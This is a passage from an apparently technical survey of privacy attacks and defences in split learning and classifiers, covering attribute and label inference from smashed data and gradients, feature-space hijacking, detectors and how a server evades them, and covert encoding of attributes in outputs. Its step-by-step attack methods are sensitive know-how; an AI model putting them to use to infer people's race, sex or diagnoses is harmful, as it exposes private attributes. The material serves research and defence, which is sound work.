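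### Matching the defence to the leak

The table separates what a model reveals specifically about its training records from what it lets an attacker infer about anyone.

| Defence | Leakage about training records | Inference about anyone | What still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding or hiding scores | Weakens tests that need scores | Weakens attacks that need scores | Label-only attacks |
| Relying less on the attribute | No guarantee | Reduces what queries add | Imputation and proxies |
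| Removing exposed records | No clear benefit | No clear benefit | The white-box attack |
| Differential privacy | Limits it, if ε is small | Reduces it only if the noise damages the pattern | Attacks on population patterns |
| Randomised smoothing | No guarantee | Hides small differences between inputs | Imputation within the interval |

Balancing the training data, which narrows the gaps between groups, also belongs with inference about anyone.

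The defences can complement each other. A hospital could train with differential privacy to protect the patients who supplied the data, and smooth the model's answers to protect people who use the service later. An attacker could still use the model to learn something new about the population. Preventing this would require restricting access to the model or leaving the pattern out of it, which would make its predictions less accurate.

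## Reading attributes from the data a client sends in split learning

Unlike most query attackers, a server in split learning may know none of a person's attributes, but it receives smashed data computed from their complete record. If the record is a photograph, the smashed data can contain thousands of numbers.

An honest-but-curious server can use ordinary supervised learning to turn these numbers into a guess at, say, the person's race. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, describe the attack, which has three steps:

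1. Collect pairs (a, t), where a is the smashed data for a record and t is that person's sensitive attribute.
2. Train an attack model to predict t from a.
3. Apply the attack model to the smashed data of people whose attribute the server doesn't know.

The natural baselines here are the base rate and, if the server has the label, the best guess from the label alone. Imputation from a partial record isn't the right baseline, because the server has no such record.

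### Where the pairs come from

Song and Shmatikov, and Zheng and Li (2022) in *InfoCensor*, assume that the attacker can run any input through the client's layers. This assumption is realistic in split inference if a company trains the whole network and installs the first layers on its customers' phones. The company keeps a copy of those layers, so it can feed them public photographs of people whose race or sex it knows. Higgins, Razavi-Far and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Split Learning*, study this kind of system, in which the server queries a "shadow" copy of the client's part.

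During split training, the server never receives the client's layers. But when several clients take turns, each starts from the layers the previous client left, so a single colluding client has the current version. *Mitigating Attribute Inference in Split Learning via Channel Pruning and Adversarial Training* (Alhindi, Al-Ahmadi and Ben Ismail, 2026) suggests a colluding client as the source of the pairs. This is easy to arrange in a service anyone can join, where the server's operator can enrol as a client, but much harder among a few hospitals that know one another. The colluder also has to keep supplying pairs, because the layers change at every training step and old pairs go out of date.

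A server might also already know the attribute for some users, for example from their account profiles, and could then form pairs without access to the client's layers. If it has none of these sources, it can train an imitation of those layers and pass public data through it.

In these experiments, the attacker has many pairs to learn from. Song and Shmatikov's attacker has half as many records as the network's training set, or about 9,000 faces in one test. Alhindi and colleagues train the attack model on 70% of each dataset's labelled test images and test it on the other 30%. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, the attacker gets 7,000 pairs from the same population as the images under attack. Higgins and colleagues use 1,000 or 2,000 pairs. Zheng and Li found that the attack's accuracy against an undefended network rose with the number of pairs, so an attacker with only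 a few dozen would probably do worse than the published figures.

### Why layers trained for one task reveal other attributes

A network trained to predict a person's sex from a photograph can also learn to recognise race, even though the task doesn't require it. Training adjusts the layers to make the correct label easy to read, and the loss doesn't penalise them for keeping other information. Song and Shmatikov use the term "overlearning" for this tendency of a network to learn attributes that are not part of its task.

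They tested it on seven datasets, reading the activations of the last fully connected layer before the output. The table shows the attack model's accuracy in percent. The last two columns show its accuracy after two attempts to remove the attribute.

| Data and task | Sensitive attribute | Commonest value | Attack | After adversarial training | After information penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
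| Medical records: mortality index | Age band | 16.0 | 32.5 | 32.0 | 26.6 |
| UTKFace photos: sex | Race | 42.5 | 62.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| FaceScrub photos: sex | Identity | 1.4 | 33.7 | 30.2 | 10.6 |
| Places365 photos: indoors or outdoors | Type of scene | 1.4 | 31.0 | 12.6 | 2.3 |
| Tweets: author's age | Author | 6.9 | 38.5 | 34.3 | – |
| Yelp reviews: score | Author | 15.9 | 33.1 | 27.3 | – |
| PIPA photos: identity | Two faces from one photo | 68.5 | 88.0 | 70.0 | 82.0 |

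Some attributes in the table are related to the labels, although the paper says that they are neither finer versions of the labels nor correlated with them. A type of scene, such as a kitchen, is a finer version of "indoors", and a person's identity determines their sex. In the UTKFace photographs, however, the sex label reveals almost nothing about race. The association between the two is 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1 (Cramér's V), yet the attack on race beats the base rate by about 20 points.

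The attack works even when the network is trained on faces of only one race. Song and Shmatikov trained four more sex classifiers, each on a different race, and attacked them using test photographs of all four races. The attack identified race correctly for 60.8% to 62.0% of people, almost the same as before. The attack model still needed labelled examples of every race.

To find out why, the researchers compared networks trained for the original task with networks trained to predict the sensitive attribute. Their lower layers learned very similar features, and did so early in training. Both tasks may start from the same edges, shapes and textures, which would explain the similarity. The researchers also conjecture that varied training data leads a network to learn more general features. In one test, a sex classifier trained on photographs of 500 people moved further from its random starting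 point than one trained on the same number of photographs of 50 people. However, the researchers report no comparison with an untrained network, so some of the leak may be information that even untrained layers would pass on.

An attacker can also reuse the trained features. Song and Shmatikov put them in new models, which they trained on sets 2% as large as the original training data. These models predicted race 4.7 points more accurately than models trained from scratch, and a tweet's author 13 points more accurately. With sets 10% as large, the gains were 2.2 and 7.3 points. There was no consistent gain on the medical records, although Song and Shmatikov write that models with reused features always did better. As with the Texas hospital network, a trained model helps most when the attacker has little data.

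### Why removing the attribute failed

Song and Shmatikov tried two ways of "censoring" the activations. The first works like the adversarial debiasing used for fairness, except that the second network, called a proxy adversary, predicts t from the activations a instead of from the outputs. The main network minimises

task loss − γ · (proxy adversary's loss).

The second method uses mutual information, I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. It maximises

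I(a; y) − β · I(a; x) − λ · I(a; t),

which keeps information about the label y while removing information about the input x and the sensitive attribute t. The settings γ, β and λ control the strength of each penalty.

Adversarial training mostly protected the attribute against the particular attack model used in training. A new attack model of the same design, trained after the network was finished, could still infer the attribute. Earlier work had reported better protection, but its tests used logistic regression, a weaker attack model than the one used in training. Raising γ didn't solve the problem, and on the UTKFace photographs and the Yelp reviews it made the attack more accurate.

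The researchers then gave the attacker a way to undo some of the censoring. The attacker trains a separate network to predict race from photographs, then trains a transformation T to make the censored activations resemble that network's activations, a_aux, by minimising ‖T(a) − a_aux‖². The attack model uses the transformed activations. This raised accuracy from 53% to 59% on race and from 30% to 40% on identity in FaceScrub. The 40% is higher than the 34% from uncensored activations, which suggests that the ordinary attack had missed some of the information in them.

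The information penalty worked better but often reduced accuracy on the task. On the PIPA photographs, accuracy at recognising people fell from 77% to 30%. Both methods also need a list of attributes to remove and training examples that differ in those attributes, so neither could have removed race from the networks trained on a single race.

Song and Shmatikov conclude that censoring can't suppress overlearned information, but their results are more mixed. On Places365, the information penalty cut the attack's accuracy to 2.3%, close to the base rate, while the network's accuracy fell by less than 2 points. The transformation recovered only 0.8 points of the attack's accuracy.

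### Recent measurements on undefended networks

Three later studies attacked undefended networks before testing their own defences. Alhindi and colleagues split ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, partway through. Higgins and colleagues split VGG16 and ResNet50, two larger image networks that detect lipstick, and tried to infer whether the person was wearing a hat. Zheng and Li used small networks on faces and medical records. Figures are percentages.

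| Study | Data and task | Sensitive attribute | Base rate | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alhindi and colleagues | FairFace: sex | Race | about 19 | over 90 |
| Alhindi and colleagues | CelebA: smiling | Sex | about 61 | over 90 |
| Alhindi and colleagues | CIFAR-10: type of object | Living or not | 60 | over 90 |
| Higgins and colleagues | CelebA, VGG16: lipstick | Hat | 50 | 87–94 |
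| Higgins and colleagues | CelebA, ResNet50: lipstick | Hat | 50 | 71–90 |
| Zheng and Li | UTKFace: age | Sex | about 52 | 82 |
| Zheng and Li | UTKFace: age | Race | about 43 | 68 |
| Zheng and Li | Medical records: mortality index | Sex | about 55 | 59 |

Only Higgins and colleagues state a base rate. They picked equal numbers of people with and without hats. The other base rates are estimates. FairFace has seven racial groups of similar size, about 61% of the faces in CelebA's test set are women, and six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 are animals. The UTKFace rates come from Song and Shmatikov's version of the data. The 55% for medical records is the level at which attacks on Zheng and Li's best-protected networks settled.

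The CIFAR-10 result shows very little because the task label determines the private attribute. If a picture is labeled as a frog, for example, it shows a living thing. The server is supposed to learn the type of object anyway, so it could infer the "private" attribute from its own prediction.

The FairFace result is more than 70 points above the base rate, which is impressive if it holds. But the network itself, trained on far more photographs, predicted sex correctly for only 84% of people, and sex has two values in this data. It is odd that an attack model trained on fewer examples did better on an attribute with seven values. The CelebA result is easier to accept, because smiling is only loosely related to sex and sex is usually visible in a photograph.

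The hat experiment has small test sets, 400 images for VGG16 and 200 for ResNet50, so each accuracy has a margin of error of a few points. The true baseline may also be above 50%, because the server could predict hats better than chance from its lipstick prediction alone if people in hats wear lipstick less often than others.

These studies show a weaker leak from tables of patient data than from pictures. Accuracy for sex was only 4 points above the base rate, and Song and Shmatikov's attack placed patients in the right one of nine age bands only a third of the time. The high accuracies all come from pictures, where the sensitive attribute is often plain to anyone who sees the input.

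### The depth of the cut

A client can keep more layers for itself, at the price of more computation. In theory this can only help. Each layer works from the output of the one before, so

I(t; a at a deeper layer) ≤ I(t; a at a shallower layer),

and a perfect attacker could never do better with a deeper cut. Real attack models are not perfect, and a deeper layer may arrange the remaining information in a form that is easier to use.

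Higgins and colleagues cut VGG16 after its 4th, 8th and 12th convolutional layers. The attack that inferred whether someone wore a hat was right for 90%, 88% and 87% of people in one run, and 94%, 91% and 89% in another. On ResNet50, depth made no clear difference. Deeper cuts reduced the quality of reconstructed images far more. The similarity between one test photograph and the version the attacker recovered, where 1 is a perfect match, fell from about 0.8 after layer 4 to 0.57 after layer 12. Deeper layers lose the exact position of each pixel long before they lose the presence of a hat. Song and Shmatikov's attack worked even at the last hidden layer, so cutting an undefended network deeper does little to protect attributes.

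### Imitating the client's layers

A server with no colluding client and no copy of the client's layers can still build a substitute. Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, call their version SDAR. It needs auxiliary data from the same domain as the client's, with labels, but no query to the client's layers. Alongside ordinary training, the server repeats these steps:

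1. Pass auxiliary records x′ through an imitation of the client's layers, f̃, and then through the server's own layers. Adjust f̃ to predict the labels y′ correctly, keeping the server's layers fixed.
2. Train a discriminator, d₁, to tell the imitation's activations from the client's real smashed data, and adjust f̃ to fool it.
3. Train a decoder to turn the imitation's activations back into the auxiliary records.
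4. Train a second discriminator, d₂, to tell real auxiliary images from images decoded from the client's data, and adjust the decoder to fool it.
5. Apply the decoder to the client's smashed data.

Step 1 works because the server's layers have adapted to the client's. Only activations in a similar "language" will lead them to the right label, so they guide the imitation towards the original. Together, the first two steps minimise

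ℓ(f_server(f̃(x′)), y′) + λ₁ · ℓ_BCE(d₁(f̃(x′)), 1),

where ℓ_BCE is the usual loss for a yes-or-no classifier and 1 stands for "real smashed data".

The discriminators distinguish SDAR from PCAT, an earlier attack that relies mainly on the first kind of guidance. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes how PCAT's imitation follows the client's progress through training, which keeps it from settling on mismatched features. The imitation can still overfit the auxiliary data, and PCAT's decoder then fails on the client's records.

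Zhu and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10, with half the images at the client and half at the server. When the client held 15 of the network's 20 layers, SDAR's mean squared error was 0.021 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a typical error of about 15% of the brightness range. PCAT's mean squared error was 0.057. Removing both discriminators from SDAR raised its error to 0.061, and removing only the first raised it to 0.058, so nearly all their benefit comes from the first, which makes the imitation's activations look real.

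The attack works even when the server's knowledge is fairly poor. With auxiliary data only 5% as large as the client's, the error rose from 0.021 to 0.030. When the server didn't know the design of the client's layers, the error rose to 0.026. Wider layers made the attack more successful because the client then sends more numbers about each record. However, the auxiliary data can't contain classes that the client's data lack, so the server must know roughly what the client is training on.

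Another passive attack, UnSplit, needs no auxiliary data. According to *LightSplit* (2026), it requires only the design of the client's layers, and alternates between adjusting a guessed input and adjusting a guessed copy of those layers. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the images it reconstructed were unrecognisable. Many wrong inputs can produce the right smashed data when paired with a wrong copy of the layers. UnSplit also took nearly two hours per training step, compared with less than a fifth of a second for SDAR.

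### From a reconstructed input to its attributes

If the server recovers a recognisable photograph of a face, its operator can look at the picture or run an ordinary classifier on it to learn the person's apparent sex or whether they wear glasses. The reconstruction exposes every attribute visible in it, including ones nobody thought to protect. More directly, the server can pass public records with known attributes through its imitation of the client's model and train an attack model on the outputs paired with those attributes. Zhu and colleagues tested neither approach. Their images are of objects and animals, and an average pixel error doesn't show whether a small detail of a face would survive reconstruction.

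An attribute can leak even when the input can't be recovered. Higgins and colleagues could not reconstruct photographs from ResNet50, but their attack model still recognised hats with up to 90% accuracy on the same network. A client that tests only for reconstruction can therefore miss the leak.

### When the label is the sensitive attribute

The labels that the client keeps in the U-shaped variant may be the most sensitive part of the record, such as a cancer diagnosis in Khan and Michalas's example. Label inference is attribute inference with t = y, and the server can use the same three steps with labelled examples of smashed data. This case is unusually easy because training is meant to make the activations differ by label. The server also receives gradients that depend on the label, whereas it wouldn't receive gradients that depend on an attribute like ethnicity.

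Liu and Lyu (2022), in *Clustering Label Inference Attack against Practical Split Learning*, show how those gradients give the label away. At the input to the last layer, the gradient for one record is

∂ℓ/∂a = (ŷ − y) · W,

where ŷ holds the predicted probabilities, y has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, and W holds the last layer's weights. Suppose that there are three diagnoses and the network, early in training, gives each a probability of 1/3. Every patient with the first diagnosis has ŷ − y = (−2/3, 1/3, 1/3), and every patient with the second has (1/3, −2/3, 1/3). The weights are the same for all of them, so patients with one diagnosis produce the same gradient. The attacker sorts the gradients into as many clusters as there are classes and names each cluster from a single labelled example.

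With gradients from the last layer, this recovered every training label on all six datasets. The table gives results, in percent, for harder conditions. "First layer" means the gradient has passed back through all the later layers. The smashed data come from the last hidden layer after training.

| Data | Random guess | Gradients at first layer | Smashed data: training records | Smashed data: new records | Network's own accuracy on new records |
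|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (10 digits) | 10 | 99.9 | 89.1 | 88.9 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 10 | 74.5 | 99.7 | 72.3 | 79 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 1 | 22.1 | 81.4 | 26.0 | 50 |
| Tissue images (cancer or not) | 49 | 96.4 | 99.7 | 85.0 | 81 |

On new records, the attacker is at best about as accurate as the network, because the smashed data can only reflect what the layers extracted from the input. The layers were trained on the true labels of the training records, and on CIFAR-100 the attack is three times as accurate on those records as on new ones.

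Clustering the smashed data works better the closer the cut is to the output, where the classes are furthest apart. For cuts further from the output, Shabbir and colleagues describe a variant that first extracts features from the smashed data with a pretrained model.

SDAR can infer labels too. In the U-shaped variant, the server also trains a model to imitate the client's last layers, replacing some of its auxiliary labels with random ones so that the model doesn't just memorise them. On CIFAR-10, SDAR inferred about 98% of the client's training labels at every cut the researchers tried, where random guessing would get 10%. PCAT's accuracy fell to the level of random guessing at the deepest cut.

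## A server that trains the client's layers to reveal an attribute

A malicious server can retrain the client's layers, whereas an honest-but-curious server can only read what those layers already pass on. At each step of split learning, the client updates its layers with a gradient from the server, but it can't see which loss the server used to compute it. Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020) used this weakness to build the feature-space hijacking attack in *Unleashing the Tiger*. In 2026, *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* still describes it as a prominent example of an active attack.

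The server drops the agreed task and trains the client's layers to imitate a network of its own, whose activations it can already interpret. It needs public records of the same kind as the client's, such as face photographs if the client trains on faces, but it doesn't need to know the design of the client's layers, their parameters or even the task.

### Replacing the gradient

In the first version of the attack, the server wants to reconstruct the client's records. It trains three networks. The pilot, f̃, turns public records x′ into activations of the same size as the smashed data. The decoder turns those activations back into records. The discriminator, D, estimates the probability that a set of activations came from the pilot rather than the client. When the client sends smashed data a, the server does the following:

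1. It adjusts the pilot and the decoder to minimise ‖decoder(f̃(x′)) − x′‖², the error in recovering the public records.
2. It adjusts D to minimise log(1 − D(f̃(x′))) + log D(a), which pushes D towards 1 for the pilot's activations and towards 0 for the client's.
3. It computes a loss for the client, L = log(1 − D(a)), and returns ∂L/∂a in place of the gradient of the real task.

The client then updates its layers as usual, and its next smashed data look a little more like the pilot's activations. The loss is −0.11 if D gives the client's data a probability of 0.1, and −0.69 at 0.5, when D can no longer tell the two sources apart. Once the two kinds of activations overlap, the server applies its decoder to the smashed data. The passive attack SDAR also uses a discriminator, but to fit an imitation to the client's layers rather than to change those layers, as hijacking does.

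The attack recovered handwritten digits within about 1,000 steps and faces within about 3,000. Pasquini and colleagues tried four cut layers and found that a deeper cut slowed the attack but barely changed the final error. With only 900 public photographs of skin lesions, the server could reconstruct images from a separate collection of 10,015. Keeping the labels at the client, as in the U-shaped variant, doesn't help, because the server sends made-up activations to the client's last layers and ignores the gradient that comes back.

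### The attribute version

To infer an attribute, the server swaps the decoder for a classifier C and uses public records with known values t′ of the sensitive attribute. Step 1 becomes

minimise ℓ(C(f̃(x′)), t′),

where ℓ is the usual classification loss. The other two steps stay the same. C is a single linear layer, so the pilot has to place men and women, for example, on opposite sides of a flat boundary. The client's layers learn to copy this arrangement, and the server then applies C to the smashed data.

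Pasquini and colleagues tested this on the gender labels of two face datasets, CelebA and UTKFace, in different combinations of private and public data. In every combination, the attack's accuracy passed 90% during training, in fewer steps than a full reconstruction takes. Always guessing the more common gender would be right for roughly 50% to 60% of people in these datasets. In another test, the server identified which of 40 people each photograph showed. It reached perfect accuracy within a few early steps, compared with 2.5% for random guessing, but it needed labelled photographs of those same 40 people beforehand.

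These results don't show how much accuracy the hijacking adds, because the researchers didn't run an honest-but-curious server on the same networks. Alhindi and colleagues' passive attack did about as well on CelebA. The clearer advantage of hijacking is that the server needs only labelled public photographs, whereas the passive attack learns from pairs of smashed data and known attributes. In principle, hijacking can also make the client's layers preserve an attribute that honest training would discard. That could matter most for tables of patient data, where passive attacks did little better than the base rate, but the gender and identity experiments used only faces.

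The method also has a built-in source of error because the discriminator compares whole collections of activations, not individual people. If half the public faces are women but 60% of the client's are, matching the two collections perfectly would put at least a tenth of the client's people on the wrong side of the boundary. A server that knows the client's base rate can avoid this by choosing public records with the same rate.

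### Watching the gradients for signs of hijacking

Pasquini and colleagues thought clients would struggle to detect the attack. A client holds only part of the network, so it can't test the whole. If it asks for evidence of progress, the server can train a separate, honest model and show that model's results instead. Later detectors therefore examine the gradients, and most of them rely on the absence of labels in the hijacker's loss.

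Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2021), in *SplitGuard*, have the client occasionally send a batch of records with random labels. An honest server's gradients should change sharply, because learning the wrong answers pulls the layers away from learning the right ones. A hijacker's gradients should stay much the same. The client throws away the updates from these fake batches and compares three sets of gradients: F from the fake batches, and R₁ and R₂, a random division of the regular ones, R. Its score is built from

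S = [θ(F, R) · d(F, R) − θ(R₁, R₂) · d(R₁, R₂)] / [d(F, R) + d(R₁, R₂)],

where θ is the angle between the sums of two sets, in radians, and d is the difference between their average lengths. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The client then squeezes S into a score between 0 and 1, here 1 / (1 + e^(−7S)), and suspects an attack below 0.9.

Suppose the two halves of the regular gradients differ by 0.3 in angle and 0.1 in length. If the fake gradients differ from the regular ones by 1.2 in angle and 0.8 in length, S is 1.03 and the score is above 0.99. If they differ by only 0.35 in angle and 0.12 in length, S is 0.05 and the score is 0.59.

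*SplitOut* (Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues, 2023) detects hijacking without fake batches. Before the real training starts, the client trains a copy of the whole network on 1% of its own data and saves the gradients. Gradients from an honest server lie closer together than those from a hijacker, so the client can use a standard outlier test to compare each gradient the server sends with the saved ones. It raises an alarm when the test flags most of the last ten as outliers.

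The table shows how often each detector raised a false alarm in 100 honest runs. The "fast" policy reacts to a single low score, and the "voting" policy waits for a majority of group averages to be low. All three detectors caught all 100 hijacked runs on each dataset.

| Detector | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Share of first epoch before detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SplitGuard, fast | 1% | 9% | 20% | 90% | 2–12% |
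| SplitGuard, voting | 0% | 0% | 2% | 11% | 55–70% |
| SplitOut, 1% of data | 0% | 0% | 2% | 14% | about 1% |

(An epoch is one pass through the training data.) False alarms are more common on harder tasks, because a network that has learned little reacts weakly to wrong labels. Since most servers are presumably honest, false alarms can outnumber correct ones. If one server in 100 is malicious, 10,000 runs on CIFAR-100 under the voting policy would produce 100 correct alarms and about 1,090 false ones, so only about 8% of the alarms would be real.

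SplitOut's false alarms fell to zero when the client simulated training beforehand on more of its data. But the simulation requires the client to run the entire network, which split learning is meant to avoid. If the client doesn't know the server's exact design, it can simulate training with a smaller network, though on the two CIFAR datasets it then needs more than half its data to bring false alarms close to zero. SplitGuard requires less computation, adding about 22% to the time for an epoch on CIFAR-10.

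### Comparing records with the same label

In 2023, Fu, Ma and colleagues showed in *Focusing on Pinocchio's Nose* that a server can evade SplitGuard. Any server that is also learning the real task can spot records with false labels, so it can respond to those as an honest server would and hijack training on the rest. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CelebA, the resulting scores were indistinguishable from those of honest training, and on CIFAR-10 the reconstructed images were about as good as before.

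Their own detector, the Gradients Scrutinizer, sends no false labels that the server could detect. It relies on the same regularity that lets a server infer labels from gradients. It compares gradients by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the earlier example with three diagnoses, the ŷ − y vectors of two patients have a similarity of 1 if their diagnoses match and −0.5 if they differ. This contrast weakens as the gradients pass back through the server's layers, but an honest server's gradients should still be more alike for examples with the same label than for examples with different labels.

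At each step, the client calculates

gap = average similarity for pairs with the same label − average similarity for pairs with different labels.

It combines the gap with two other signs of hijacking: how much the two sets of similarities overlap, and how erratically their averages move from step to step. Detection starts at step 50 and uses the last ten scores. The Scrutinizer detected the original attack at step 59, its first opportunity, on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CelebA and ImageNet. By then, the server could reconstruct only meaningless images. Using batches of 16 records instead of 64, or an uneven mix of labels, made the similarities noisier, but the detector still worked. A client whose records all have the same label couldn't use the detector because there would be no pairs with different labels to compare.

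Fu and colleagues also offer a proof that the gap is zero on average under hijacking, but its conclusion is too strong. Although the hijacker's loss contains no labels, pictures of cats and lorries produce different activations, so their gradients can also differ on average. The experimental results are better evidence than the proof.

A hijacker can try to avoid detection by making its gradients depend on the labels, for example by blending in gradients from the real task. This also weakens the attack, since part of each update then goes toward the real task. SplitGuard detected every run in which the server gave the two losses equal weight, and SplitOut detected at least 98%. The Scrutinizer detected the attack even when the real task made up 80% of the mixture, although on MNIST and CelebA the server looked honest at first. It also detected three other attempts to imitate label-dependent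 gradients, as well as the attack that evades SplitGuard.

All these detectors assume that the client knows the labels, which it does in both the basic and the U-shaped protocol. In the U-shaped protocol, the server doesn't have the labels, so it can't easily tell which records SplitGuard has mislabelled or produce gradients that depend on the labels. Fu and colleagues argue that the server could infer the labels first, and cite an attack that gets 97.5% of them right after one epoch. But SplitGuard's policies all reach a decision before the first epoch ends, so the server would have to infer the labels well enough much sooner.

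The main gap in this evidence is that the detectors were tested against reconstruction and the planting of hidden triggers in the client's layers, but not against attribute inference. The attribute version returns the same kind of label-free gradient, so the detectors should recognise it. But it succeeds in fewer steps, so a delay in detection may do more harm. The voting policy took about 550 steps to detect hijacking on CIFAR-10, and a face still too blurred to identify a person may already reveal their sex. Erdoğan and colleagues also warn that their method might fail against a server that trains honestly for a while before attacking, because even honest gradients from later epochs may differ from those in the rehearsal.

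Detection also doesn't help against a server that returns honest gradients. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024) presents a passive attack whose reconstructions are almost the same as the hijacker's, and *LightSplit* describes SDAR as matching the hijacker's reconstructions too.

### Why private training only delays the attack

A client could also apply differentially private training to the gradients it receives. Gawron and Stubbings (2022), in *Feature Space Hijacking Attacks against Differentially Private Split Learning*, tested this defence against the reconstruction attack on handwritten digits. Without differential privacy, the attack produced clear images after 10,000 steps. At ε = 10, the images were much worse after 10,000 steps but accurate after 100,000. At ε = 0.5, the error was still high after 100,000 steps, though falling steadily.

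They conclude that differential privacy "can at most delay" the attack. It limits what the trained layers retain about any one record, but the attack doesn't depend on what they retain. The client computes the smashed data from the real record each time, and the noise is added to the training updates, not to the smashed data. If the noise is mild enough for the layers to learn the real task, they can usually learn the hijacker's task as well.

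Erdoğan and colleagues point out that a delay still helps a client that is also running a detector. The delay is probably shorter against the attribute version, which needs fewer steps to begin with.

### Hiding an attribute in ordinary outputs

Hijacking depends on access to the smashed data, but a company that trains a complete classifier needs only its outputs. Suppose the company's app detects smiles, runs entirely on the user's phone and sends back only its confidence scores. Malekzadeh, Borovykh and Gündüz (2021), in *Honest-but-Curious Nets*, show that the company can train the classifier so that those scores also encode the user's sex. The attack works even if the user inspects every parameter or encrypts everything except the output. The paper's title applies "honest-but-curious" to the classifier, but the company does more than study what it receives, because it chooses the training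 objective.

A smile score can carry a second piece of information because many scores lead to the same label. In a hypothetical code, a score far from the decision threshold means "woman" and a score close to it means "man".

| Smile score | Label | Hidden attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Not smiling | Woman |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Not smiling | Man |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | Smiling | Man |
| Above 0.8 | Smiling | Woman |

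To train such a classifier, the company adds the entropy of the output, H(ŷ) = −Σ ŷᵢ log ŷᵢ, to the ordinary loss ℓ(ŷ, y). Entropy is low for confident scores and high for hesitant ones: 0.29 bits for a score of 0.95 and 0.81 bits for 0.75. The training minimises

- β_y · ℓ(ŷ, y) + β_s · H(ŷ) for women, and
- β_y · ℓ(ŷ, y) − β_s · H(ŷ) for men.

The weights β_y and β_s set the balance between detecting smiles and encoding sex. The company recovers the attribute by checking whether the entropy is above a threshold.

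This works only for attributes with two values. The second method trains a small attack model alongside the classifier to predict the sensitive attribute t from the output. If t̂ is its prediction, the classifier minimises

β_x · H(ŷ) + β_y · ℓ(ŷ, y) + β_s · ℓ(t̂, t),

so the two networks work out a code between them. The first term is optional and keeps the outputs confident.

The second method is especially effective if the app sends raw scores, the numbers that a classifier converts into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores, so raw scores of 3 and 1 give the same probabilities, 88% and 12%, as 13 and 11. The classifier can therefore store the attribute in the overall level of the scores without changing the probabilities.

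The table gives results for smile detection on CelebA, in percent. The probabilities column shows results from the entropy method, and the raw-scores column shows results from the second method. The last column is the accuracy of a classifier trained openly to predict the attribute.

| Sensitive attribute | Ordinary smile detector | Encoded in probabilities | Encoded in raw scores | Open classifier |
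|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth open | 79.6 | 89.1 | 93.4 | 93.4 |
| Sex | 68.2 | 94.2 | 97.2 | 97.7 |
| Heavy make-up | 61.0 | 85.3 | 88.6 | 88.9 |
| Wavy hair | 57.9 | 72.4 | 76.7 | 77.3 |

The ordinary detector was right about smiles 92.2% of the time, and none of these encoding detectors was more than about half a point worse. The ordinary detector's outputs reveal little beyond the smile itself. Guesses of a person's sex from those outputs were 68.2% accurate, which is close to the base rate, since two-thirds of the people in the training images were women. Guesses of whether the mouth was open were 79.6% accurate, close to the 77.5% that anyone could reach by assuming that smiling people have their mouths open and others don't. The large leaks here came from deliberate training, unlike the accidental leaks from hidden layers.

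The method also works for attributes with more values. On UTKFace, a classifier that sorts people into three age groups encoded five racial categories in its raw scores. The company could correctly infer race for 76% of people, compared with 47% from an ordinary classifier, and age predictions were no less accurate. When the classifier gave probabilities instead of raw scores, the company could correctly infer race for 68% of people, and age accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

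### Why the encoding is hard to spot

Checking the classifier's accuracy doesn't expose the hidden encoding, because the classifier still does its advertised job. An unusually high number of uncertain outputs is a more promising sign. On UTKFace, with three age groups and three racial categories, the average entropy was 0.48 bits for an ordinary age classifier and 0.72 to 1.05 bits for classifiers that encoded race in their output probabilities. But the company can use the β_x term to keep the entropy low. One classifier trained this way had an average entropy of only 0.33 bits and still revealed race for 70% of people, compared with 58% for the ordinary classifier. Its accuracy in predicting age was less than one percentage point lower.

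A suspicious user could try to damage the code by pruning, which sets the smallest parameters to zero. Pruning up to half of the parameters barely affected the classifier's accuracy at its task, but in several settings it also left most of the hidden signal intact. Training a replacement on the original's outputs isn't safe either. Malekzadeh and colleagues had a user train a network with layers half the size on the user's own unlabelled photographs, to reproduce the smile probabilities from the company's classifier. The copy learned the code as well. The company's attack model correctly inferred sex from the copy's outputs for 91.6% of people, compared with 92.7% for the original.

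Sending only the label, without the scores, would limit these codes, because a classifier could then encode a person's sex only by changing the label. That would reduce accuracy unless sex and smiling were already related. But many services need the scores, for instance to combine predictions from several models.

An auditor could find the code by training an attack model on the outputs, as the company does, but this requires records labelled with the sensitive attribute. The company is more likely to have such records than its users are. The auditor also has to guess which attribute to test. Malekzadeh and colleagues give the example of chest X-rays, from which neural networks can predict a patient's race although clinical experts can't. An auditor of a diagnostic model might not think to check for an attribute that doctors can't see in the image.

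## Countermeasures in split learning

Checking gradients can detect a server that retrains the client's layers, but not one that follows the protocol and studies the data it receives. To defend against the second kind of server, the client has to change the smashed data, either by removing information about the sensitive attribute or by making the data unreadable. The server's layers need this data for the agreed task, so removing information may also lower the task's accuracy.

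### Weakening the link between input and smashed data

Vepakomma, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *NoPeek*, train the client's layers so that the smashed data a depend less on the input x. They minimise

α₁ · DCOR(x, a) + α₂ · ℓ(ŷ, y),

where ℓ is the task loss and the weights α₁ and α₂ set the balance. DCOR is the distance correlation, which, as *Can We Use Split Learning on 1D CNN Models* (2020) explains, is 0 for independent quantities and 1 for fully dependent ones. To calculate it, the client measures the distance between every pair of inputs in a batch and between every pair of smashed data, then compares the two tables of distances. If similar photographs always produce similar smashed data, the distance correlation is high. Because the smashed data would leak most in the first training steps, the client can start by lowering the correlation on its own, before it sends anything.

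In one experiment, the distance correlation fell from 0.6 to 0.22, while accuracy fell much less. Most of the faces that an attacker reconstructed from the protected data were unrecognisable.

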